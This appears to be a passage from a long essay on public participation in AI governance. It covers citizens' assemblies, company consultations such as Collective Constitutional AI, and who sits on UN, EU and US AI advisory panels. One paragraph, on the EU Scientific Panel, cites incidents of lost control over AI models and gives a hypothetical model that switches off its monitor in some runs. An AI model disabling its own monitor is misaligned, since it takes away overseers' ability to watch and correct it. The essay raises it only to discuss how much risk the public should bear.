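If a political theorist has no better claim than an engineer to say how much risk the public should bear, an obvious alternative is to ask the public. People who favour this can accept that theorists are good at analysing arguments, but they think those who have to live with a decision about AI should make the value judgements it involves.

### The democracy deficit

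Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, argues that although nearly everyone agrees AI should serve the common good, the agreement is shallow. Many policy documents list similar values, such as fairness and human rights, but people disagree when they have to say what fairness requires, whom it covers and how much future generations count. Coeckelbergh regards these as political questions, and thinks that companies and governments tend to skip them by moving straight from a vague value to a detailed law or a technical fix. He calls this a "technocratic shortcut", and it is part of what he means by a "democracy deficit" in AI governance. A panel of theorists that announced what fairness requires would depoliticize the question in the same way.

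One of his examples is the EU's AI Act. A small number of negotiators settled crucial parts of it in December 2023, and he complains that citizens could neither take part nor contest the result. This is a little unfair, since some of the negotiators were elected members of the European Parliament, and the whole Parliament voted on the text the following March. His complaint fits the companies better, because their unelected executives and boards decide what the common good means for a chatbot that people use all over the world.

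Coeckelbergh accepts a role for experts within democratic limits. Drawing on the republican tradition, he holds that citizens have a right to be heard and a duty to help work out and bring about the common good. That is a lot to expect when most people have jobs and families and will never read a model's safety report. A mini-public avoids this problem by giving the demanding work to a few people for a short time.

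### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue, deliberate and give recommendations. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly. Suppose a government wants to know when officials may hold back an AI model, and for how long. An assembly on this question would typically go through five steps:

1. **Selection.** Organisers invite several thousand people at random. From those who accept, they draw a second lottery so that the final group of, say, 65 resembles the population in age, sex, education and region.
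2. **Briefing.** Members hear from engineers, officials, companies and critics, and question them. In a good process they can also ask for witnesses whom the organisers left out.
3. **Deliberation.** Members talk in small groups. Facilitators keep time and stop anyone from dominating.
4. **Recommendation.** Members draft proposals and vote on them, often with a threshold well above half.
5. **Response.** The government says which proposals it accepts and gives reasons for rejecting the others.

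The second lottery matters because a simple one can easily miss small groups. If 2 percent of the population is blind, a simple draw of 65 people has a 27 percent chance of including no blind people (0.98 to the power of 65). But the organisers can correct only for the traits they thought of, and people who accept the invitation probably care more about politics than people who ignore it.

Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, argued on the podcast Denizen that choosing members by lottery also changes their incentives. Members can't run for re-election and have no campaign to pay for, so lobbyists have less to offer them, and members can think beyond the next election. But voters can't punish a member who does a bad job.

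Deliberation is hard to do well online. The think tank Demos ran a trial on adult social care in the London borough of Camden, described in its *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. More than 1,200 residents answered an opening question, and 41 of them, selected at random to reflect the borough, then met for three online sessions. Part of the discussion was audio only, which Demos thought might make people more willing to speak, but several participants said they would rather have seen each other.

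The government's response to citizens' proposals is often the weakest step in a consultation. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, a group of 150 people, without filtering them. He then rejected three immediately, and his government weakened others.

### Theorists as designers

Political theorists helped to invent these procedures, so consulting citizens doesn't remove theorists from the process. James Fishkin of Stanford developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample answers a questionnaire, studies and discusses the issue, and answers the questionnaire again. The participants don't have to agree. The second set of answers is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information. For a government, a deliberative poll is more useful than an assembly for learning how far opinions change, but less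 useful for getting a worked-out proposal.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued that a large, varied group chosen at random can find better solutions than a few experts, because its members notice different things. In June 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang applied the idea to AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Landemore also advised OpenAI on the grant programme it started that year.

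The people who design a mini-public have some power over its result, because they make choices such as which traits of the population its members should match, who briefs them and how large a majority a proposal needs. Fishkin and Landemore are experts on these choices, but they have also spent much of their careers arguing for public deliberation, so a government that asks either of them whether to hold an assembly should also ask a sceptic.

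### What the companies tried

Between 2022 and 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic asked members of the public about their products. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* gives the figures for Meta. OpenAI published its own accounts in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) and *Collective alignment* (2025). Anthropic's researchers described the company's consultation in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which they wrote with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

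| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups | Two more forums, on generative AI |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | Discussed chatbots' transparency, cultural sensitivity and data retention | No permanent forum |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, with $100,000 each | Built and tested ways of consulting the public | A "Collective Alignment" team at OpenAI |
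| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them | A new principle on disability rights for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked chatbot answers and gave reasons | Some changes to OpenAI's rules for its models |

Meta's forums came closest to mini-publics. Meta ran the first with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, and participants discussed the issues with one another. Landemore thinks the forums proved that deliberation can work on a large scale, but she doesn't mention any rule that Meta changed because of them.

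Anthropic's experiment went furthest technically, because its researchers trained a model on the results. Participants contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered out of scope, which left 275 statements. To choose among these, Huang and colleagues used a formula. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other, and each statement received a score:

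score = (share of group A that agreed) × (share of group B that agreed)

The cut-off was about 0.72. Suppose group A has 65 percent of participants and group B has 35 percent. If everyone in A and 60 percent of B agree with a statement, it has 86 percent support overall but scores 0.60 and fails. If 86 percent of each group agree with another statement, its overall support is the same, but it scores 0.74 and passes.

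The formula partly addresses a complaint in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because a large majority can't pass a statement that most of the smaller group opposes. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds, so it wouldn't help a disabled participant whom the rest of group A outvoted.

Protecting the smaller group also left the public's constitution without a position on whether AI should put the common good before individual rights. One proposed statement was that it should, and another was roughly the opposite, but neither had enough agreement between the groups to be included. Political theorists have argued over this question for centuries, and the model's answers would still have to reflect some position on it whenever a user's request raised it.

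Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that about half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff wrote. The public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test and was no worse at language or mathematics. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model. The evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers called the difference small, and a constitution with the same emphasis on disability might have had the same effect whoever wrote it.

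When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it didn't repeat the exercise. Landemore says a small internal team wrote the document with input from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic has since been talking to philosophers, clergy, lawyers and civic leaders, and hopes these conversations might inform the constitution. They do more to widen the range of experts it consults than to involve the public.

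Many of OpenAI's grant teams found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. The Collective Dialogues team produced guidelines on how a chatbot should discuss vaccines and other topics, all with more than 72 percent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority always outvoted them.

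In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI gave people prompts on contentious subjects and asked them to rank four possible answers to each. It had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. This doesn't show that the public endorses the rules, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and participants saw only examples that the company had picked. They also judged the answers alone, so the exercise was a survey rather than a mini-public.

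OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested, and postponed or rejected others after internal review. It said that it was less likely to adopt changes to its higher-ranking rules. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals were what they had meant. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that it is still investing in this kind of consultation. Landemore thinks that the 2023 programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

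### Governments and global assemblies

Governments have started to hold mini-publics of their own. The Brussels region devoted its fourth citizens' climate assembly, in autumn 2026, to responsible digital technology. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes an assembly of about 65 residents who make recommendations to the regional government, with advice from a panel of experts. Two of the experts come from FARI, an AI institute run by two Brussels universities, and specialise in involving citizens. The assembly's subject is wider than AI, and it is too early to say what the government will do with the recommendations. For the United States, *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) points to the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, Utah's Common Ground Panels on AI, and California's online programme for public deliberation,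 Engaged California.

Nobody has yet held a global citizens' assembly on AI. Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a global citizens' assembly, but that its first subject would be climate. In July 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance, published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue.

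Landemore proposed a faster route in August 2026. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and would have a draft "constitution" within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions, and national assemblies and a global one could later replace it. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found that AI models often hold more extreme values than the people in international surveys. In the draft's defence, she argues that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. But women often had to fight for generations to win the vote, and a first draft can be hard to replace.

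In September she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, gave an assembly a different job. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the race between the United States and China as a "stag hunt", a game in which each player would rather cooperate but only if the other does too. Some invented payoffs show how this works:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 4 | 0 |
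| You race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that your rival slows down, then slowing down is worth 4p to you on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing down is therefore better when p is above two-thirds. A country that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or slow down will race, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Landemore and Tang conclude that countries need assurance more than coercion. They want independent evaluators to check what the companies are doing, and a citizens' assembly to serve as a witness that all sides trust. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments.

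The argument depends on the payoffs. If a government thought that racing alone was worth 5, it would race even if it were sure that its rival would not, so no witness could change its decision. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may well see the race that way. It is also unclear why either government would trust a group of strangers more than its own intelligence services, or whether Chinese members could speak freely. An assembly seems better suited to saying how fast people want AI to develop than to vouching for anyone's compliance.

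### Sponsors who set the question

In a speech summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Chwalisz welcomed the companies' experiments but objected that the companies set the agenda and often leave out key questions, that nothing binds them to follow the answers, and that the processes fall short of established standards. She asked whether deliberation that a company commissions about itself can ever be real oversight, or is only a sophisticated form of "legitimacy-seeking".

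Her criticism of the agenda seems right. Lazar and Pascal make the same point when they distinguish democratic input from democratic control. Anthropic let people write their own statements, which most surveys don't allow, but the moderators removed one saying that people with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI. That may be a bad idea, but it concerns who should have AI, and the exercise was only about how a chatbot should behave.

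Chwalisz objects to filtering out people who know little about AI, as Anthropic did by accepting only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers did this because participants in their pilots had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. But an assembly can brief members who know little about AI, and people who have never used a chatbot may still lose their jobs to one. Citizens seem able to cope with the subject after a briefing. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* reports that members of one public assembly recognised the trade-offs in medical AI and face recognition, though this is far from showing that they weighed them well.

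If the results were binding, the rest of the public would be bound by members it didn't choose. The political theorist Cristina Lafont regards expecting millions of people to defer to a few picked by lottery as another shortcut. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes giving citizens a limited but real power. A council of 100 people, serving for two years after a three-month briefing, would select three AI constitutions, and federal contracts would depend on the choice. An elected legislature could set up and abolish such a council, which partly answers Lafont. The proposal would not answer Chwalisz, since the council would choose among constitutions that AI companies had written. A more modest reform would require the sponsor to let members add questions and to reply publicly to every recommendation by a fixed date.

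### Politics without power

Scholars who study parties and social movements object for a different reason: they think enthusiasts for mini-publics want democracy without politics. Members of an assembly are strangers with no stake in a common organisation, who reason together and then go home, whereas people in ordinary politics join unions, churches and parties to pursue their interests, and learn to compromise because they will face the same opponents again. On this view, AI companies like mini-publics because engineers are comfortable with a process that collects opinions efficiently and avoids conflict.

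These critics favour cases like the American dispute over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the discussion at first, but later had to include patients and donors' families. The argument took ten years and left some people unhappy, but most of those involved could accept the result.

The critics are right that an assembly has no power of its own. If 65 people recommend that a hospital keep doctors in charge of drug doses and the hospital ignores them, they can do little except complain publicly. A nurses' union can strike, but it speaks for nurses, and patients who have no organisation might be better represented by an assembly chosen by lottery. Ten years is also far too long for a decision about a model due for release next month. Assemblies and organised groups can work together if unions, patients' groups and companies give evidence to the assembly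 and then campaign for or against its recommendations. The critics themselves allow citizens' juries a supporting role.

### Who should do what

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates four jobs: setting values, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It recommends assemblies for the first and last. Diagnosis needs speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secrecy, and an emergency leaves no time for an assembly to meet. But citizens can decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. Adding the theorists gives a division of labour like this one, with the GPT-5.6 delay as the example:

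| Task | Best suited |
|---|---|
| Say how much risk of an attack is worth bearing for a better defensive tool | Citizens |
| Show what a proposed rule implies for other cases, or where two proposals conflict | Theorists |
| Find out whether the model can attack a browser | Neither (engineers) |
| Decide this week whether to delay the release | Neither (officials, within limits set beforehand) |
| Set those limits, such as a maximum delay and a right of appeal | Both, with lawyers |
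| Judge afterwards whether officials acted legitimately | Both |
| Write the question and the briefing | Both |

Citizens, not theorists, should have the final say on how much risk is acceptable, because citizens bear the risk and training in philosophy doesn't seem to make people's verdicts more reliable. Parliament would still have to turn their answer into law. Theorists are more useful once a citizens' assembly has a draft. The assembly might vote to let officials delay any dangerous model and also to forbid them to act on secret evidence, without noticing that most evidence of danger will be secret. A theorist could point out the conflict and describe a few ways to resolve it for the members to choose from.

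Reviewing a past decision requires both citizens and theorists because "legitimate" has a descriptive and a normative sense. Citizens can say whether they accept what officials did, but their acceptance alone would establish legitimacy only in Weber's descriptive sense. A theorist can set out standards that officials might have had to meet, such as giving reasons or allowing an appeal, and citizens can then argue about which standards matter and whether the officials met them.

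A theorist could do the most harm when writing the question for a citizens' panel. "How long may the government delay a dangerous model?" presupposes that the government may delay one at all, and a republican, a libertarian and an official would each word it differently. It is safest to have theorists who disagree draft the question together and to let the panel's members change it on the first day.

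## Who sits on public AI advisory bodies

So far, governments have put most of their questions about AI to panels of experts rather than assemblies of citizens. Nobody seems to publish a count of the political theorists on those panels, so the counts below are original. The narrow count covers only specialists in political theory or political philosophy. The broad count adds other philosophers and legal scholars who work mainly on what political institutions ought to do.

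| Body | Members | Narrow count | Broad count | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 40 | 0 | 1 | Official biographies |
| EU Scientific Panel, 2026 | 60 | No count | No count | Names and nationalities |
| EU Advisory Forum, 2026 | 174, plus 5 permanent | No count | No count | Members' sectors |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, 2025 | 31 named | No count | No count | Job titles |
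| US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 | 27 | 0 | 1 to 3 | Press roster |
| US "Super Intelligence Force", 2026 | No list found | No count | No count | Name of its leader |

The numbers in the table are based on short descriptions of members, which often omit the subject of a doctorate. For example, a computer scientist on the UN panel could have written a thesis on John Rawls, though this is unlikely.

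### The UN panel, member by member

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the rules for choosing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The criteria were outstanding expertise in "artificial intelligence and related fields", an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders, but the rules do not guarantee a place to any discipline. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. After an open call, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 for three years.

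The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* give this breakdown:

| Main field | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, AI, engineering and natural science | Yoshua Bengio and 33 others | 34 |
| Philosophy | Mark Coeckelbergh | 1 |
| Journalism | Maria Ressa | 1 |
| Media research and children's rights | Sonia Livingstone | 1 |
| Economics | Leslie Teo | 1 |
| AI governance | Andrei Neznamov | 1 |
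| Medicine | Bilal Mateen | 1 |

Some of these placements are arguable. The table lists Teo as an economist because he was formerly chief economist at GIC, a Singaporean investment fund, but he now runs a project that builds a language model for Southeast Asia. Aleksandra Korolova's post at Princeton covers public affairs as well as computer science. Maximilian Nickel leads research at Meta on the alignment and democratic governance of advanced AI, which comes close to a political theorist's subject, but the rest of his biography describes a scientist who chairs a leading AI conference. Reclassifying them would change the 34 slightly but would not add a political theorist.

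Both counts depend on how one classifies Coeckelbergh. His official biography describes him as a philosopher of technology and an expert on AI ethics, and doesn't mention political philosophy. Anyone who relied on it alone would leave him out of the narrow count and probably the broad one. But he also wrote *The Political Philosophy of AI*, the article on the democratic deficit in AI governance, and a 2026 article called "Technofascism". Anyone who regarded these as his main publications would include him in both counts.

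The first table leaves Coeckelbergh out of the narrow count because he became known for his work in the philosophy of technology, but includes him in the broad count because much of his recent work is about how democracies ought to control AI. The panel therefore has no political theorists on the narrow count and one, or 2.5 percent, on the broad count. The next closest candidate is Neznamov, who chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, but his biography doesn't describe him as a philosopher or a legal scholar.

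Five members work for large companies that build AI: one each for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Employees of these companies outnumber political theorists on the panel by at least five to one. Several other members founded or help run smaller firms, including Román Orús, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such interests but doesn't bar candidates who have them. These interests don't show that the members are biased, and the members presumably know things about advanced AI that a professor would struggle to find out.

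### What the UN panel wrote about power

Although the panel is short of political theorists, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) discusses who holds power over AI several times. According to the report, companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, against 15 percent for China. The panel also cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. As a result, the panel writes, many decisions about training data, safeguards and releases "sit inside private firms". It warns that this concentration could help authoritarians and weaken democratic accountability.

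Lazar and Pascal start from similar facts and argue that a few people at a few companies are making a choice that belongs to the public. The panel describes the concentration and its likely effects, but doesn't ask what would entitle a company to make these decisions or whether the public would first have to authorise it. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, came closer to those questions in his own remarks. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, he said that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI, and called for an international and democratic approach.

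In one place the panel relies on political theory without setting out the other side. Its chapter on democracy states that the concentration of computing power and data creates a risk of authoritarianism, and cites two critics of the big technology companies, Coeckelbergh in "Technofascism" and the economist Yanis Varoufakis in *Technofeudalism*. A liberal who worries more about governments could answer that several rival companies are a useful check on a state that would otherwise control AI by itself. That answer may be wrong, but it is familiar, and the panel's job includes documenting disagreement. A second theorist with different views might have insisted on adding it.

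The citation is weak evidence that Coeckelbergh took part in the drafting, since a colleague or a member of the UN's staff could have added it. Better evidence is that candidates had to commit to meeting, drafting and reviewing, and that the panel met in person for three days and online more than 60 times in about three months. But the published text doesn't show who wrote which passage, and the members agreed to it only in broad terms, so an outsider can't tell whether he changed anything. The panel also cites a paper on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues, but to support the point that methods of evaluating AI are poorly developed.

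Some of the panel's value judgements are easy to miss because they look like definitions. For example, the panel wants AI to create "good jobs", which it defines as jobs with fair pay, autonomy and a reliable path to social dignity. Few people would object to this definition until they had to say what fair pay is. An economist can estimate what AI will do to translators' wages, but someone also has to decide whether a translator who now earns half as much for correcting a machine's drafts is paid fairly.

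### The EU's two bodies

The rules for the EU's Scientific Panel would have allowed a wider mix of people. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) calls for scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise (the last is roughly knowledge of how technology and society affect each other), and mentions fundamental rights and equality as examples. When the Commission invited applications, it asked for expertise in general-purpose models, the impacts of AI or related fields, giving examples such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and thresholds for computing power. It now calls the panel's members "leading technical experts" and lists eight areas of expertise, which include testing what models can do, measuring computing power and assessing cyberattacks, but not law, rights or democracy.

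These descriptions may make the panel look more technical than it is. The European Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) also lists "societal impact" among the members' areas of experience. The public list gives only names and nationalities, so readers can't tell from it whether members such as Judith Simon, Jean Gové or Roxana Radu belong in either count. A full count would require reading the 60 biographies that the Commission publishes separately. At least one member, Simon, is a philosopher. She works on the ethics of information technology, but that alone isn't enough to put her in the broad count.

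Members' affiliations are not much help in identifying their disciplines either. According to the University of Cambridge, the panel includes three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where both philosophers and computer scientists work. One of the five, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel. The five make up a twelfth of the panel. The EU allows at most three nationals from each of its member countries but sets no limit for institutions. The UN's limit of two per affiliation would have ruled out at least one of the centre's three current members.

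The EU has stricter rules than the UN on ties to companies. Members of its panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This would exclude Gabriel of Google DeepMind and the five members of the UN panel who work for large companies. The rule protects the advice from one kind of bias, but the panel loses some of the people who know the most about how companies make decisions.

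A theorist on this panel might have little to do. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors, all chosen for their expertise and availability. At three people per task, a full panel of 60 would need 20 tasks to use every member once. If most tasks are about measuring computing power, a philosopher could serve for two years without working on a task. Members can also prepare alerts about dangerous models on their own initiative, but an alert needs 31 votes on a full panel.

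Even so, the panel will have to make value judgements. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of AI models, and about how well people can still monitor such models. If a model switches off its monitor in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and customers run it a million times a day, the monitor fails about 100 times a day. Engineers can measure that rate and perhaps reduce it. But whether 100 failures a day justify an alert depends partly on how much risk the public should bear, and the panel's 31 engineers have no special claim to decide that.

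The Advisory Forum seems better suited to such questions, since its members are supposed to represent different interests. The European Commission chose 174 of them from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and three organisations that write technical standards. But these categories can't be used to count theorists, because a member from academia could just as well be a lawyer or an engineer.

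The Forum's balance is already in dispute. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* reports that 36 of the 174 members represent registered non-profits. ECNL, which defends civil society organisations, complains that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that promote rights and the public interest. The European Commission's *Article 67* summarises the legal requirement that both commercial and non-commercial interests have a place. ECNL's figure measures this only roughly. Trade associations often register as non-profits, so the share of rights groups could be lower than a fifth. University researchers may have no commercial interest, so the non-commercial share is probably higher.

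The Forum's job is also narrower than its membership suggests. Its members advise on how to apply the AI Act, including on technical standards, and write opinions on request. A member could argue in a meeting that no company should build a system more intelligent than people, but the Forum has no obvious occasion to give an opinion on it. In 2018, by contrast, the Commission asked an expert group for ethics guidelines.

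### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also sponsor a report that is independent of both the UN and the EU. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content, in reviewing the evidence on general-purpose AI. Bengio, a computer scientist, has a prominent place in three of the main attempts to tell governments what is known about AI, as chair of this project, co-chair of the UN panel and a member of the EU panel. Carina Prunkl is a philosopher who has worked on the ethics of AI. Someone so near the top of the author list has probably done more to shape the report than most members of a panel could, which is a reason not to judge influence by membership counts alone.

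The writers also have an advisory panel nominated by governments. The UK government's July 2025 notice on the *International AI Safety Report* lists 33 places for countries and international organisations, with 31 people named and two places awaiting nomination. Judging by their posts, most members are officials, chief science advisers or computer scientists. At least two, Andrea Monti of Italy and Abby Warren of the United States, work as lawyers for their governments. That work alone would not put either of them in the broad count, because government lawyers mostly work on what the law is or what their client wants to do.

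It can also be hard to tell from a job title whether someone is a political theorist. The Dutch nominee, Haroon Sheikh, is a senior research fellow at the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy, a title that an economist, a lawyer or a political philosopher could have. The list therefore doesn't give a reliable count of theorists, although it suggests that governments mostly chose people who already run their science or technology policy. That makes sense if the panel's purpose is to get governments to accept the report, but it is less useful for finding out what the report is missing.

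### American bodies and a disputed count

In August 2023, Mittelsteadt wrote that only four members of the US National AI Advisory Committee had nontechnical backgrounds. He described the other 22 as technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. He also classed every member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or a bureaucrat from a technical agency. Earlier administrations set up both bodies, and these figures do not show who advises the government now.

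The first roster of the advisory committee, which Government Technology published in 2022, has 27 names, one more than Mittelsteadt's total. Somebody may have left in between. The larger discrepancy is in the number of nontechnical members, which changes a great deal with the rule for counting them:

| Who counts as nontechnical | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mittelsteadt's four members, whom he doesn't name | 4 of 26 | 15% |
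| Everyone outside technology companies and university departments of computing, engineering or data | 11 of 27 | 41% |
| The same 11, plus company staff whose job is ethics or privacy | 15 of 27 | 56% |

The 11 are two law professors, a psychologist, six leaders of non-profits, the director of a trade union federation's technology institute, and the president of a software industry group. Counting David Danks, whose chair covers both data science and philosophy, would add one to either of the last two rows. The four company employees are an ethics officer, an AI ethicist, a privacy officer, and a director of data ethics.

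Mittelsteadt's rule counts a Silicon Valley executive as technical whatever she studied. Jack Clark, the co-founder of Anthropic whom Government Technology lists as "Jason", was a journalist before he worked in AI. The rule is defensible if the worry is that people in the technology business share a point of view, because a lawyer who has spent 20 years in that business may share it too. But his figure of 22 doesn't mean that 22 members had trained as engineers. If the worry is that the committee lacks knowledge of law, labour or psychology, the higher figures are more informative, and the committee looks much less one-sided.

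None of these figures is a count of political theorists, since nontechnical members also include people such as psychologists and trade union officials. The roster has no theorists on the narrow count. On the broad count it has one to three out of 27 members, or 4 to 11 percent, which is more than on the UN panel under any reasonable coding. The clearest case is Frank Pasquale, a law professor who argues for rules to make companies answer for their algorithms. Daniel Ho, a professor of law and political science at Stanford, could also count, though much of his research is about how agencies perform in practice. Danks could count if the rule were stretched to include his work on ethical AI.

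The committee also had a more openly normative job. Besides competitiveness and the state of the science, it was to advise on police use of AI and on legal standards to protect privacy, civil rights and disability rights. That may be why its members included law professors and a philosopher. If so, giving panels questions that call for theorists' expertise could help get theorists appointed.

President Trump's advisers come from a narrower group. TokenPost's *Trump Appoints Tech CEOs to AI Advisory Council, Signaling Policy Push* reported that he named 13 technology leaders as the first members of a revamped presidential council on science and technology, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. TokenPost mainly covers cryptocurrency, so its report is weak evidence about the full list. If its description is right, both counts for those 13 are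 almost certainly zero.

Less is known about the task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026, which the Washington Examiner reported under the name "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He was previously a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and has worked privately in law, business and academia, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). He would therefore be in neither count. The administration does not seem to have published the names of the other members, although a list may exist. Without a published list, nobody outside the government can say which disciplines the task force includes, or whether its members have money in AI companies.

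### Who takes the normative questions

A defender of these panels could say that it doesn't matter how many political theorists sit on them, because a scientific panel is there to supply facts. Nobody objects to the shortage of philosophers on earthquake panels. This argument is fairly good for the UN panel. Its members come from the United States, China, Russia and dozens of other countries whose governments disagree about what makes power legitimate. If the panel said who should control advanced AI, many of those governments would probably stop trusting its findings on cyberattacks and jobs too.

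McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel's questions are political whatever its mandate says, because somebody has to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity and which policies deserve attention. His best example is the panel's advice to poorer countries. The panel warns that a few companies control AI, yet it suggests that poorer countries attract private investment and build more computing capacity, which could make them more dependent on the same companies. He thinks the panel focuses on countries' exclusion from the AI economy, and that the problem may instead be who controls that economy.

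He also complains that the panel recommends no reforms to redistribute control. That is partly unfair, because the General Assembly told the panel not to prescribe policy. But the panel does make recommendations on other subjects. It writes, for example, that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent change is to regulate the design of persuasive systems as well as what they produce. Its mandate therefore doesn't explain why it makes no similar recommendations about control.

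A panel can study normative questions without answering them. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, yet its 2014 assessment still had a chapter on social, economic and ethical concepts, with the philosopher John Broome as a lead author. A similar chapter on AI could set out the main arguments about whether companies need the public's permission to build advanced systems, and show which arguments depend on disputed facts. It would describe disagreement about values the way other chapters describe disagreement about wages. One theorist could draft it, but it would be harder to dismiss if two or three with different views did.

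If scientific panels don't address these questions, another body must, and at the UN that is supposed to be the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly assigned it the ethical implications of AI, human rights, accountability and human oversight, and the panel presents its findings there. Secretary-General António Guterres said that the first Dialogue, in July 2026, would begin to turn the science into shared action (United Nations, 2026). Governments have a better claim to make such decisions than the panel's 40 scientists. But the Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, which at eight hours a day would give each of the UN's 193 member states about five minutes to speak, even if nothing else were on the agenda.

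The Dialogue's co-chairs summarise what people said, and in 2027 they will hold talks among governments to agree on priorities. The panel analyses the evidence beforehand, but the resolution doesn't provide for anyone to do the same for the competing arguments. A minister could therefore arrive in New York with a careful account of each country's computing power but no comparable analysis of who ought to control it. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may discuss military AI, which excludes some of the hardest questions about power.

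In the EU, elected legislators made the main value judgements when they passed the AI Act, and the Commission makes many of the remaining ones as it applies the law. The Forum can advise on these if asked. In the United States, officials make such judgements with little public explanation. Intelligence officials have a large role, with one setting the threshold for dangerous hacking ability and another leading the new task force. Congress could take over more of these decisions, and has a stronger claim to make them than the officials do.

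The UN and the EU could both hear from political theorists without changing their panels' membership. The UN panel can set up working groups, consult outside experts informally and publish briefs on particular subjects, and it already plans a brief on how well AI governance tools work. In the EU, three members of the Scientific Panel can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with stakeholders, and the panel's secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. For example, three engineers on the panel who were unsure whether 100 failures a day were too many could request a hearing with theorists who disagree about it and some of the people who would bear the risk.

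## Philosophers and political theorists inside AI companies

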